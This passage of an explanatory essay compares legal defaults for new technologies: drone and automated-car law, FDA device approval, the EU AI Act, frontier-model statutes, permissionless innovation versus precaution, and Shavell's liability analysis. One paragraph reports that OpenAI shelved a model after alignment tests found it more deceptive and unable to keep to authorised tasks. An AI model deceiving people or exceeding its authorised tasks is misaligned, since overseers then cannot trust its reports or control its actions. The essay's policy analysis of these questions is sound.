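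The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the ruling. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears such appeals, reversed it. The regulations defined an aircraft as a device "used or intended to be used for flight in the air", and the Board held that this definition covered Pirker's model whether or not it carried a pilot. It sent the case back for a decision on whether he had flown recklessly. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting that he had.

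The Board decided only that the rule on reckless flying applied to drones, not that commercial drone flights were illegal. But treating drones as "aircraft" also subjected them to other rules, since federal law generally requires aircraft to have registration and airworthiness certificates, and their pilots to have licences. The FAA continued to treat commercial flights without an exemption as unlawful, and it granted thousands of exemptions before a general rule for small drones took effect in August 2016. A business that had relied on Geraghty's decision would have had weak permission for one day.

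Drones and automated cars fared differently partly because of how legislators had defined their terms. When Congress first regulated aviation in 1926, it defined an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight. State vehicle codes mostly place their duties on a driver, and an automated car may not have one. A rule that describes what a machine does will generally cover more new machines than a rule that describes who operates them. But it can also cover things that nobody wants to regulate, such as Geraghty's paper aeroplane.

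### General-purpose AI models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no counterpart to the vehicle code. No US law in force in December 2026 appears to require developers to get approval before releasing one. California comes closest with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they deploy a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it does not let officials veto a release. A similar New York act is due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to give federal testers early access to their models.

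The decision to release a model therefore belongs to the company that made it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A cautious regulator might have made the same decision as OpenAI, but a competitor with lower standards could have released a model with the same test results.

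A company's own standards can acquire some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. A company that promises the public more safety than it delivers may also be deceiving its customers. Federal law has forbidden such deception since 1938, when Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power over the broad category of "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

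The FTC used this power in an AI case in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. No federal statute mentioned facial recognition in shops, but the FTC argued that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions. The company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

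In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena does not establish a violation. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test is better suited to a business that harasses its customers than to an AI model whose worst effects might fall on people who never used it.

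### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

American law on medical devices reverses the default, so a product can be illegal to sell merely because it is new. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1976, a new type of device falls automatically into the strictest class, which requires approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The maker can avoid this by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, or by persuading the FDA that a lower class is safe enough.

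IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, went through this process. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image, and no earlier device did the same job. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 and put it in the middle risk class, with special safety requirements. Makers of similar programs could then seek clearance by comparing their products with IDx-DR, so the first firm bore much of the cost of getting a new kind of device authorised.

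The default depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Software marketed for diagnosing eye disease is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that can comment on a photograph of an eye usually isn't if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis. The FDA has also announced that it does not intend to enforce its requirements against many low-risk health apps. A patient may therefore get medical advice from an AI system that nobody has tested for that purpose, while a narrower and probably more accurate program waits for clearance.

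The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets different defaults for different uses. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin applying in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them.

| Category | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
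| High-risk uses | Screening job applicants; credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | Safety components of lifts and toys | Similar duties, combined with the checks on the product | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation and a copyright policy, with safety duties for the most powerful models | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
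| Everything else | Spam filters; most video games | Few or no new duties | n/a |

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself and then declares that the system complies. This is self-certification, as with American cars, rather than prior approval. Outside assessors have a larger role where the AI is part of a product that already needed their approval.

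Developers in the lowest-risk category may get more than weak permission. According to the Act's first recital, part of its introductory text, the Act prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly authorises the restriction. A recital is not binding by itself, but a firm could cite it against a national government that tried to ban a spam filter.

General-purpose models do not need approval in Europe either. If the computing power used to train a model reaches a set threshold, the developer must notify the Commission and must then assess and reduce the most serious risks. It does not have to wait for permission to release the model, but the Commission can fine it afterwards and require it to withdraw the model from the market.

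## Should new AI be lawful until prohibited, or prohibited until approved?

The presumption of legality describes where the law starts. Whether it should start there is a separate question, and legislatures have sometimes decided it should not, as with new medicines. Smith's 2014 paper makes only the descriptive claim, so a reader could agree with all of it and still think Congress should ban automated vehicles until somebody has tested them.

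Supporters of permissionless innovation want the law to allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. Their opponents often rely on the precautionary principle, under which a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, published the book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014 and applied its argument to cars in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* (Thierer and Hagemann, 2015). The paper starts from the 33,561 people who died on American roads in 2012, about 92 a day. It cites a think tank's estimate that automated vehicles would save 1,100 lives a year if they made up 10% of all cars, and 21,700 at 90%. A rule that delays these cars therefore leads to deaths too, but nobody can identify the victims, and nobody blames an official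 for a crash that an automated car would have avoided.

On these figures, if a year's wait at the start delays every later stage of adoption by a year, the total number of lives lost approaches the number saved in a full year at the highest level of use, which is more than 20,000. The estimates date from 2013, before any driverless taxi service existed, and they depend on the assumption that the cars crash far less than people do. Waymo has since published data that support this assumption for its own cars.

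Thierer and Hagemann also argue that people find safer ways of doing things only by trial and error. They quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that if you can do nothing without first knowing how it will turn out, you can't do anything at all. Waymo learned by trial and error in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and its cars sent more requests for help than its remote staff could handle. The company had planned for single failed signals but not for a wider failure. However, it could have learned this without trial and error, because a federal advisory committee had warned about failed signals and power cuts a year earlier. Smith (2026), who was the committee's vice-chair, notes the warning in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*.

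Thierer and Hagemann rely on the courts to address harms that occur, and expect liability law to keep adapting. They would make an exception for an invention that poses a "serious immediate threat" to the public. They are less fair to supporters of the precautionary principle, which they describe as a demand that developers prove their inventions will not cause any harm. Most approval regimes require less. The FDA, for instance, did not expect the eye-disease program IDx-DR to catch every case.

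### Montana's right to compute

Some legislators want to make it harder for future regulators to restrict AI that is lawful by default. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on the private use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and those laws often fail it.

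The act defines computational resources to include software, algorithms, sensors and machine learning, and it treats a permit requirement as a government action that needs justifying. A Montana city that wanted to require permits for delivery robots would arguably have to justify doing so, whereas a city elsewhere might need only an ordinary power to regulate its pavements. The act therefore turns a weak permission into a protected one, giving the robot's owner what Hohfeld would call a partial immunity.

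The immunity is weaker than it looks. The act is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can repeal it or override it with a later law, and it does not limit the federal government. Its findings trace the right to the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression, but the right would survive a repeal only if Montana's courts agreed. It is also unclear whether a purpose still counts as one of the act's "lawful purposes" once the legislature has banned it. The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. If an AI system that makes consequential decisions controls critical infrastructure, the operator must write a risk management policy, but only "after deploying the system".

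### Unlawfulness by default

Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2022) propose "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk AI in *From Transparency to Justification*. Each developer covered by the proposal would first assess its own system's risk and certify the result. A high-risk system would then be unlawful until an authority approved it, and the developer would have to prove that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable.

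Malgieri and Pasquale argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) that regulators who act only after harm are at a disadvantage. Companies know more about their systems than regulators do and often have far more money. They can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and a lawsuit can take so many years that major damage happens before a court sets a precedent.

A late ban can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both decisions were justified, but they write that many users were distressed to lose a service they had come to depend on. This is a good answer to Wildavsky, because trial and error works best when stopping the trial does little harm.

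A licence can also permit one use of a system and forbid another. Researchers have found that machine learning can detect signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people move a computer mouse. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to use this for early diagnosis, but would forbid a company from making the same inference if it intended to discriminate against the people it identified. Under the presumption of legality, both uses would be lawful unless another law, such as one on disability discrimination, prohibited the second.

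The proposal is weak at its first step because the developer's own assessment determines whether a system needs approval. A company that expects a refusal therefore has a reason to rate its system as low-risk. The standards are also vague. No system is perfectly accurate, so a licensing authority would have to decide how many errors to accept from a hiring or credit-scoring program.

Other proposals concentrate on the most powerful general-purpose models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying such models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus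 that developers can do so safely and strong public support for it. Banning development as well as release makes sense if a model could cause harm while its maker was still testing it or after somebody stole it.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids risky choices would forbid every option. A regulator who blocks automated cars risks deaths caused by human drivers, and one who blocks a diagnostic program risks deaths from diseases that doctors miss. Sunstein thought the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks, often the new ones, and overlook the rest.

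Defenders of prior approval can reply that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. An authority that wrongly blocks a model can approve it next year, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot get them back. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms, where it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. Malgieri and Pasquale likewise hold that some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed" afterwards.

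But deaths in ordinary crashes while robotaxis are delayed are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone cannot justify waiting. It matters more whether society will still be able to correct the mistake. Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that it will, which is reasonable for robotaxis, because a state can order a fleet off the road, but reckless for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic.

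### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety regulation and found four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. These factors cover most of the facts on which the two sides disagree about new AI.

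A firm usually knows its product better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability to prior approval. The gap is smaller for advanced AI, because developers cannot fully predict how their own models will behave. But officials who relied on the same imperfect tests might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because an approval system has to examine harmless products as well as harmful ones, while courts deal only with the disputes brought to them.

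The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm may escape being sued. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Smith told senators that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, and acknowledged having the data only after an independent expert recovered them from the car. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could sue only because they were not bound by Tesla's customer contracts, which would have forced them into private arbitration. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never find out that she has a claim.

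*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Suppose that a firm with $1 billion in assets can earn $50 million by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million. But even if every victim sues and wins, the firm cannot pay out more than its $1 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Liability therefore does not deter the firm, which expects to gain $40 million from the release, even though the expected net loss to society is $150 million, assuming that the firm's earnings measure the whole benefit.

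An authority that knew about the risk would refuse approval. A legislature could instead require the firm to insure itself against the full $20 billion. Even if the firm could find an insurer, a fair premium would be at least $200 million, more than the $50 million it stood to earn, so it would abandon the release. A firm with more than $5 billion in assets might not need such a rule, because its expected liability would exceed that $50 million.

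This creates a problem for Malgieri and Pasquale, who suggest requiring licences from the largest companies first, because small developers are the ones with too little to lose. But the largest companies have the most users and the most powerful models, and a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt any of them.

Suppose a different system yields $50 million a year and causes expected harm of $10 million a year, all of which its maker can and will pay for. Its net value is $40 million a year, so a two-year wait for approval forfeits $80 million. The review might make the system safer, but to recover that loss over the following ten years, it would have to prevent $8 million of harm a year, or 80% of the total. Liability does better in this case because the maker already pays for the harm and so has a reason to reduce it.

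A regulator assessing a new model will seldom know which of these two cases it resembles, because nobody can measure a 1% chance of disaster that precisely. This uncertainty is one reason to combine the two methods. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither reduces risk properly alone and that using both is generally better. The regulator still has to decide which systems need approval. The EU's AI Act does this mainly by listing uses, and Ebers (2024) criticises it for using closed categories and not properly weighing risks against benefits. Such a list can catch systems like the one in the second case.

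### Smith's later position

In the December 2023 slides *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, Smith asked whether the developer must prove safety or the regulator must prove danger, and what effect uncertainty should have, but the slides contain no answer.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, given to the US Senate in February 2026, Smith (2026) said that it is much harder to judge an automated vehicle's safety in advance than to evaluate its performance after a crash. He later told senators that direct proof would take millions of miles of real driving. He therefore proposed that regulators assess the company, whose trustworthiness he called the "best proxy" for the safety of its vehicles. In his view, a trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it believes this to be reasonably safe and why the public can believe it. When it fails, it admits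 the failure and makes things right. Smith also warned against relying on any one-time test, certification or approval, since vehicles stay on the road for decades.

Smith's proposal puts much of the burden on the developer without requiring impossible proof. It should work best against companies that hide information. After a human driver hit a pedestrian in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise shared a video of the collision with regulators but did not mention that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. The proposal is less useful against honest mistakes. Smith credited Waymo for publicly explaining its San Francisco failure, but its cars had added to the gridlock. Smith offers no data linking trustworthiness to crash rates, and officials allowed to judge a company's character may favour the companies they like.

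### The SELF DRIVE Act and federal preemption

While Smith was giving this evidence, Congress was considering how much authority over automated vehicles to leave to the states. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set safety standards for the vehicles, let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and preempt state laws on the vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Under federal preemption, valid federal law displaces state or local law. Waymo and other companies supported the bill through their industry group, and unions opposed it.

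Supporters of federal preemption want one national standard instead of separate state rules. States already generally may not set their own standards for vehicle equipment that a federal safety standard covers. Without preemption, a city can keep out a company that satisfies NHTSA, for reasons that have little to do with safety. A bill on deploying automated vehicles in Washington, D.C. failed in committee in November 2026 after a debate about lost jobs as well as public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). If automated cars save lives, a local veto, like a federal one, allows deaths that the cars would have prevented, and those deaths are hard to trace to the veto.

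Smith called preemption "at best premature". He pointed out that states are the ones that can order unsafe vehicles off the road, and that the federal government has not yet done the work of regulating automated driving. He also doubted that the bill would bring certainty, and listed twelve questions about its wording. One clause would not let a state prohibit a manufacturer from offering an automated vehicle for sale, while another would preserve state laws relating to sale. The preemption provision does not explicitly mention the operation of vehicles, which is a large part of what states regulate.

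The existing vehicle safety act shows how unpredictable preemption can be. One clause preserves lawsuits against manufacturers whose vehicles meet federal standards. In 2000 the Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because the federal standard had let the manufacturer choose between an airbag and an automatic seat belt. In 2011 the Court allowed a suit over a missing lap-and-shoulder belt, although the standard had also given the manufacturer a choice.

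Supporters of permissionless innovation have reason to worry about a federal statute that would displace state lawsuits as well as state permits, because state law supplies most of the lawsuits on which Thierer and Hagemann rely. Such a statute would leave the public with little protection of either kind. The SELF DRIVE Act has a clause meant to preserve liability, but Smith could not see why the clause refers to a provision that only the federal transport department can comply with.

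Smith also thinks local control makes people more willing to accept new technology, and compares it to a valve that releases steam from a boiler. He said he would "absolutely not" advise a community to ban automated vehicles, but wants communities to be free to do so.

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against it, although Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that she still expected Congress to pass a bipartisan law. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether the full committee would agree on a bill, and the committee does not appear to have voted on this one by early December.

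Congress has moved faster on lorries. In May 2026 the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a highways bill that would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that the bill could preempt at least some state and local rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a broader House draft that would displace state AI laws for three years. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
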